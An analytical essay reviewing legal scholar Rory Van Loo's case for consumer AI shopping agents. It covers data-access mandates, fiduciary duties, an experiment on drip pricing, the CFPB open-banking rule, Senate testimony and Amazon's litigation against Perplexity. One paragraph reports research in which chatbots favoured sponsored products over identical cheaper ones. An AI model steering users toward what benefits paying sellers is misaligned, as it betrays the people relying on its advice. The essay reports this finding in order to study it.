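Van Loo proposes first getting agents into the market, then making them loyal. At present, a business can usually refuse to deal with a third-party tool unless a law for its industry requires otherwise. He would reverse that default for companies above a certain size, either through laws for particular industries or through a general power for the FTC. Lawmakers might limit the duty to deal to markets with high markups or network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people join. If a company obstructed an agent and regulators did nothing, the consumer or the agent could sue.

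For shopping, he compares this to open banking, which lets customers have their bank share their account data with other firms. Under "open retail", Amazon might have to provide an API with its product information and, at a customer's request, their purchase history. An agent could then see that someone buys the same detergent every month and find it cheaper elsewhere. He adds that the rules must protect privacy and let platforms keep showing advertisements. The advertising condition may be hard to meet, because a person whose agent does all the browsing won't see the advertisements.

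Access alone would help a dishonest agent as much as an honest one. He would therefore place a fiduciary duty on some agents, as more courts have done with mortgage brokers since the 2007 mortgage crisis. Lawmakers could also ban certain payments from sellers, as Congress did with unearned kickbacks in real estate in 1974. In 2017 he recommended more disclosure, but he now stresses its limits. Some consumers take a disclosure as a sign of honesty because they don't know that the law requires it. Even if they learn that an agent earns a commission, they still can't tell whether its advice is good.

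Van Loo suggests that inspectors could check AI agents occasionally, as they do restaurants. Sellers could do some of the checking too, since a store with the lowest price has a reason to complain if an agent recommends a competitor. This is one of his better ideas, because the store knows its own price and can see where the agent ranks it.

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, also call for imposing fiduciary duties on AI agents. They describe a study by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton in which chatbots usually favored sponsored products over identical alternatives, even at double the price. Consumers may be able to prevent this with a short instruction. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), researchers reran four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and such an instruction removed the bias in all of them, except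 when the sponsored product was harmful. But people who use an agent to avoid sellers' tricks may not think to give it that instruction.

### Objections and his replies

One objection to Van Loo's plan is that the government would arguably be taking private property if it made Amazon share data that the company spent a great deal of money building. Van Loo replies that antitrust law already permits this remedy. Microsoft, for example, had to share its APIs so that users could choose other companies' browsers. He adds that competition requires informed buyers as well as enough sellers, so consumer law should be able to use the same tool. However, courts had found that Microsoft broke the law, while open retail would apply to every large retailer, including those that had done nothing wrong.

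*The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) raises a more practical objection in response to a similar proposal by two economists. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that an access requirement would override private contracts and force companies to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled on technical standards. AI agents can also send a retailer far more requests than human shoppers do, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. An API would partly solve this, because a retailer can limit how often each agent uses it.

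Rinehart also notes that few retailers exclude agents completely. Walmart, Target and others helped Google develop a common protocol for them. Voluntary cooperation doesn't fully resolve Van Loo's concern, though, because a retailer that chooses its partners can still exclude the agent most likely to send customers elsewhere.

Other critics object that he trusts for-profit companies. He replies, as he does about companies that police their business partners, that the realistic alternative is often that consumers get no help. The FTC and the CFPB can already sue an agent that deceives people. He suggests that fiduciary duties without routine inspections might be acceptable to both supporters and opponents of regulation.

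That compromise fits poorly with his own account of the history of inspection, in which Congress kept adding inspectors after crises. A fiduciary duty is also hard to enforce if the customer can't see what the agent did wrong, which was the problem with the mortgage brokers.

Van Loo concedes that consumer products are more "fragmented and idiosyncratic" than securities. One share of a company is the same as another, so an investor can judge a broker largely by price and speed. A hotel room may be cheap because it is next to a highway, and an agent has to know whether the customer would mind. His comparison of AI agents to stockbrokers therefore works better for car insurance or phone plans than for clothes. He thinks consumer markets could become more like securities markets if agents did most of the buying, but that would also make hyperswitching more likely.

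### What shoppers might lose

Even a loyal agent could deprive people of some benefits of shopping for themselves. Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, two law professors, argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026) that people express their values when they buy fair-trade coffee or avoid a company they dislike. An agent that learns from past purchases may keep following preferences its owner no longer has. A gift also means less if a program chose it. They think shopping teaches people to compare and evaluate claims, skills that are also useful in civic life.

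*What we lose when AI does our shopping* (2026) adds that people often enjoy looking forward to a purchase, sometimes more than the purchase itself. Some also resist losing control. In one study of travel bookings, participants who learned that their choices were predictable deliberately picked options that didn't match their stated preferences.

These are good reasons not to delegate everything, but they apply much more to choosing gifts and vacations than to buying car insurance or canceling a gym membership. Van Loo's consumer agents also include tools that only give advice, and he suggests that a nonprofit could offer a shopping app that considers working conditions or climate effects when products are otherwise similar. Bartholomew and Becher don't want a ban, and their proposals are compatible with Van Loo's plan. They propose standardized labels that explain how an agent makes recommendations,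 a right to take one's data to a competing agent, and an "off button" for purchases that people want to make themselves.

### Who controls the agent

A harder question for Van Loo is who will own the agents. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the companies that dominate search, social media and online shopping, or AI companies that hope to replace them, to control most agents by default. Such an agent could favor its owner's products and learn far more about a person than a website can. After several years, it might know its user so well that switching to another would mean starting over.

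They propose "agent advocates", which would answer only to the user and could run on the user's own device or a private cloud. Like Van Loo, they want regulators to stop platforms from blocking independent agents, and perhaps to require APIs. They also want governments to fund AI models and computing power that no platform owns, because an independent agent that runs on Google's model still depends on Google.

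Van Loo pays less attention to this risk. His size threshold applies to the businesses that must share data, so Google's agent could benefit from open retail as much as a startup's. He even sees a political advantage in large companies such as Google and Capital One already offering shopping tools, since they may lobby for access. They may also be best able to use that access, in which case open retail could weaken Amazon and strengthen Google.

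Kapoor and colleagues concede that independence might not last, because a company that starts out serving users may later find it more profitable to build its own platform. Van Loo's fiduciary duty would still apply after the company changed its plans, and would help as long as someone noticed the breach.

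## Does the evidence support consumer agents, and have governments adopted his proposals?

Much of Van Loo's case for consumer agents rests on history and on the experiences of startups that incumbents blocked. Neither can show how much money an agent would save people if companies let it work. He has an experiment of his own and some evidence from abroad on that question.

### The gift card experiment

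In October 2025, Van Loo, Daniel Markovits and two co-authors released an experiment on drip pricing. They set up an online marketplace and gave each of 1,608 participants $15 to spend on real gift cards. Some participants saw the full price from the start, while others saw a low price first and found out about mandatory fees later. The researchers varied the opening and final prices across 33 levels to compare small hidden fees with large ones.

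Gift cards suit this purpose well because a given card buys exactly the same things whichever seller it comes from, so anyone who pays more for it has overpaid. With most products, a higher price might reflect better quality or faster delivery.

Drip pricing raised the average price people paid for identical gift cards. The effect leveled off at about 10%, with a maximum of 13%. In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo also cites a finding that drip pricing increased spending on StubHub, a ticket website, by 21%. That figure comes from a real market, but spending there can also rise because people buy better tickets, not only because they pay more for the same ones.

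The researchers gave randomly chosen participants an automated assistant that pointed out when the same card was available for less and linked to the cheaper offer. It reduced how often people overpaid by 63%. Van Loo reports in *Consumer Agents* that an assistant cut the average overcharge by about half, though he calls the results preliminary. The first figure measures how often people overpaid and the second how much, so they can both be right if the people who ignored the assistant were also the ones paying the largest fees.

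The assistant also made transparent pricing the seller's most profitable strategy, where drip pricing had been the most profitable without it. This may matter more than any one shopper's savings, because a seller that gives up hidden fees usually does so for everyone, including people who have no assistant. But a seller that can tell who is using an assistant might show transparent prices to those customers and keep the hidden fees for the rest.

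Participants who encountered drip pricing trusted the platform less, even though an independent seller had set the fees, and the assistant reduced their trust somewhat further. A platform could respond by banning hidden fees or by blocking the assistant to protect its own reputation.

The experiment is limited because no seller withheld data from the assistant or paid it for a recommendation. Participants didn't have to find a trustworthy assistant and install it, and the assistant only had to match identical cards, which is much easier than judging whether one hotel is as good as another. In effect, the researchers tested what happens after both of Van Loo's reforms, access and loyalty, have succeeded. The result is good evidence that an honest tool with full information helps people buy standard goods, but not that the market will supply such tools or that an AI agent on a real shopping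 website would do as well.

### Evidence from Israel and Britain

Van Loo's best field evidence comes from Israel, which required supermarkets to publish their prices. Within two years, prices had fallen by 4% to 5%, even for people who had never compared them. If Americans saved the same percentage on the $2.86 trillion of retail goods in Van Loo's 2019 estimate, they would save between $114 billion and $143 billion a year. However, the savings across all retail could be much lower, because groceries are unusual in that people buy the same items every week and many stores sell them.

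The Israeli law made data available and left it to others to use. Shoppers may have switched stores, journalists may have compared the chains, or the chains may have cut prices because they could see what their competitors charged. Any of these could happen without a consumer agent, so the episode supports access mandates, laws that make businesses share data, more than it supports agents. It also slightly eases the concern that companies can sometimes keep prices high more easily when they see each other's prices. In Israel that effect, if it existed, was evidently weaker than the effects that lowered prices.

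He also cites a Bank of England paper that links open banking rules to more investment in financial startups. That finding is relevant to his claim that a lack of data keeps new companies out. But more startups don't necessarily mean lower prices, and sharing account data can hurt some people. A lender that sees a borrower's overdrafts, for example, may offer that person a higher interest rate. Bank records are also far more uniform than product listings, so open retail would probably be harder to build than open banking.

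Neither country's experience can show what happens when AI agents do much of the shopping and sellers adjust to them. In November 2026, Guo, Xu and Zhang used a theoretical model to study that situation and found that AI shopping help can weaken price competition. Suppose two stores sell tents, and most campers can't tell which would suit them, so they buy the cheaper one. If an assistant can identify the right tent for each camper, people have less reason to switch to save a few dollars, and both stores can charge more. The campers may still be better off, because they get tents that suit them better.

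A model of this kind shows that something can happen, not how often it does. It also doesn't contradict the gift card experiment, where the cards were identical and the assistant only had to compare prices. Together, the model and the experiment suggest that agents will lower prices more reliably for standard products, such as phone plans and detergent, than for products where taste matters. Van Loo's argument about inequality depends on lower prices, so an agent that finds people better products at higher prices would do little to support it.

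### The data-sharing rule that banks don't have to follow

Open banking has come closer to becoming national law in the United States than any other policy Van Loo supports. Congress provided the basis for it in section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which also created the CFPB. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, section 1033 requires financial institutions to give customers certain account data on request, subject to rules that the CFPB writes.

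The agency took 14 years to finish those rules. It asked the public for information in 2016. In October 2017 it published principles for data sharing but declined to require banks to share data, a decision Van Loo criticized. According to the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights*, the agency held a symposium and issued an early notice of rulemaking in 2020, then released an outline of possible rules in 2022. It proposed a rule in 2023 and issued the final version in October 2024.

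Under the final rule, a bank had to build a secure data connection for third parties that its customers authorized, and generally couldn't charge them for the data. Third parties had to make disclosures to customers and accept limits on how they handled the data. The largest institutions were to comply by April 1, 2026. The rule was close to the first half of what Van Loo recommends for consumer agents, since it gave a budgeting app or an AI agent a legal right to data that a bank might prefer to withhold.

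Trade groups sued on the day the CFPB finalized the rule. In August 2025, under new leadership, the agency announced that it would reconsider the rule, and on October 29 a federal court in Kentucky suspended the deadlines and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule in the meantime. The agency at first planned a quick replacement, but Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026) reported in January that the agency would go through a full public comment process instead. In August 2026, the agency sent a new proposal to the White House for review.

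That review normally takes up to 90 days, a period that ended in early November. The proposal was still under review in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide by Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing services to banks. By early December the CFPB had apparently not published it. The 2024 rule therefore remains in the federal regulations, but the CFPB can't punish a bank that ignores it.

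Two of the issues under review matter a great deal for consumer agents. One is whether banks may charge for data. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) notes that banks want to recover the cost of maintaining secure connections. That is reasonable, but a high fee could shut out a small app almost as effectively as a refusal, and Van Loo worries that expensive data pushes agents toward commissions from sellers. A cap tied to the bank's actual costs might satisfy both sides, though somebody would have to check those costs.

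The other issue is who counts as a customer's authorized representative, which could determine whether a company that runs an AI agent has any right to the data.

New York may act first. Two bills introduced there in March 2026 would prohibit fees for data transfers, cover small businesses as well as consumers, and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. They would also apply to banks in other states that serve New Yorkers. Both were still in committee in October.

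### Did regulators take the ideas from him?

Van Loo's profiles describe some of his ideas as "later implemented" by the CFPB and the FTC. The order of events is roughly right, but the phrase also suggests that he contributed to the agencies' actions, and there is little evidence that he did.

The CFPB rule is the clearest case. Van Loo called for compulsory data sharing before the agency required it. But Congress had authorized a rule in 2010, while he was still a management consultant, and the CFPB was collecting information on the subject by 2016. Financial technology companies had a strong interest in the same outcome. The agency could easily have written the same rule without reading his work. It is also generous to call the rule "implemented", since its first deadline passed without effect.

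The FTC's study of technology platforms fits Van Loo's argument that the agency had unused power over those companies. But in 1914 Congress gave the FTC the power to demand information from businesses, and the agency has used it to study many industries. A study also ends when the agency publishes its findings, whereas he wants inspectors to return repeatedly.

The FTC's policy on privacy pretexts is a closer match, because *Privacy Pretexts* makes much the same point. But the policy may also have come from antitrust cases, in which courts were already asking whether a company's stated reason for excluding a competitor was a pretext. That question is easily extended to privacy.

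Van Loo may still have influenced regulators. He helped set up the CFPB's bank supervision, and officials sometimes pick up an idea from a conversation or a conference without citing anyone. But establishing his influence would require an agency document that credits him or an official who remembers using his work. Without either, it is safer to say that regulators moved in a direction he had recommended.

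He makes a more modest claim in *Consumer Agents*, where he presents existing laws as signs of a new approach he describes. One is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets people obtain their data from a business in a machine-readable form and pass it to someone else. He doesn't say that California got the idea from him, and the law supports his argument whether or not it did.

### What he told the Senate

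His influence on Congress is easier to document, at least in that senators asked for his advice. On April 1, 2025, he testified at "Big Fixes for Big Tech", a hearing of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. The subject was broader than shopping agents. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2025), Van Loo supported the AMERICA Act, a bipartisan bill on digital advertising, and said Congress should use it as a model for other digital markets.

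He identified three principles in the bill. It would make Google and other large companies sell parts of their advertising businesses, which fits his view that courts and officials are too afraid of breakups. It would require advertising brokers to put their customers' interests first. It would also guarantee fair access to advertising exchanges and to information about them. The last two principles combine loyalty and access, as he wants for consumer agents. He told the senators that this combination reflects the model used for the New York Stock Exchange.

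He was more cautious in his written answers to senators' questions after the hearing. Van Loo (2025) told Cory Booker that a breakup needs less supervision afterwards than a rule that makes a monopolist work with its competitors. With such a rule, the government may have to settle disputes "indefinitely" as the company finds subtle ways around it. His example was a screen that Google had to show users for choosing a search engine. Google charged rivals to appear on it and stopped only under further pressure from regulators.

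Open retail would have the same problem. Amazon could comply with an access mandate and still supply data slowly, or change the format every few months. Van Loo recognizes that a small company can't keep taking a platform to court. He suggests awarding penalty payments to companies that have to sue, or having an expert agency or industry body settle disputes quickly and cheaply. These ideas are sensible, but they make the proposal less of an alternative to government supervision than it first appears.

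Amy Klobuchar asked Van Loo about her plan for an FTC office that would study what happens to markets after mergers and antitrust cases. He supported it and wrote that there is "currently insufficient evidence about the effectiveness of antitrust remedies". This answer is hard to reconcile with his prepared testimony, in which he promised a "tremendous opportunity to lower prices significantly". The Israeli law supports some optimism about access to data, but it doesn't justify the same confidence about breaking up advertising companies.

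Van Loo talked mostly about prices and competition, but the other witnesses had different priorities. In *Morgan Harper's Testimony at Senate Antitrust Subcommittee Hearing* (2025), Harper called the largest technology companies "too big to govern" and objected to their power to act as private governments. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, focused on new companies and argued in *Testimony of Garry Tan* (2025) that concentrated power had "severely limited innovation". Jason Kint spoke for a trade group of digital publishers, whose members depend on advertising. The witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Fixes for Big Tech* (2025) also includes an executive of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google.

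Several witnesses had a commercial interest in restraining the large platforms, and the sharpest disagreement came from outside the hearing. Don't Break What Works (2025), a campaign against new technology regulation, complained that the senators and witnesses had discussed rules that would raise prices and stifle innovation. Van Loo predicts that such rules would lower prices and encourage innovation, but he told Klobuchar that evidence was lacking, so the question remains unsettled for breakups.

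### Amazon against the shopping agents

While Congress considered access to advertising markets, the courts considered whether shopping agents could access online stores. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that platforms had already used against outside tools, and under a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

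The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on August 4. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. When someone asks it to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it accesses Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law.

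The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Van Loo makes much the same argument. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort", welcomed the reversal in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). On September 10, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place after Amazon challenged it.

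This ruling weakens one of the threats that Van Loo blames for the failure of earlier tools. A developer in the western states whose agent runs on the customer's computer now has much less to fear from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the ruling concerned a preliminary order, so the case continues. A court might also rule differently on an agent that logs in to Amazon from its maker's own servers, because the maker's computers would then be contacting Amazon's.

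More importantly, the court didn't require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and within two weeks of the September ruling it was relying on them. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Muse's users were told that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accused of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law.

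Contract law may serve Amazon nearly as well. The Ninth Circuit treated the shopper as the one who visits the store, and the shopper has accepted Amazon's terms. Amazon could in principle close the account of a customer who keeps using an agent, as Facebook closed Louis Barclay's, and few customers would risk that to save a few dollars on a purchase.

Amazon says it blocked Muse because the agent doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and copies account data. Meta had already said that it keeps people's passwords and payment details in secure storage, where Muse can't see them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages. Customers might well consider that an advantage if those pages steer them toward more expensive products.

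An access mandate could deal with the more reasonable of these complaints. If Amazon had to provide an API, it could require every agent to identify itself, and customers could authorize one without handing over a password. Open banking is meant to work this way. But Amazon wants more than this. A spokesperson said outside apps should respect a business's decision "whether or not to participate", and compared shopping agents to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants.

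The comparison is fair for a small restaurant, which may not be able to handle the extra orders and whose customers can easily eat elsewhere. Van Loo would also let small businesses refuse, since his proposed duty to deal applies only to companies above a certain size. Amazon is well above any likely threshold. It also sells its own products alongside those of other sellers, so it has a direct interest in keeping out an agent that compares its products with cheaper ones. Without a law like the one he proposes, Amazon can continue to keep such agents out.
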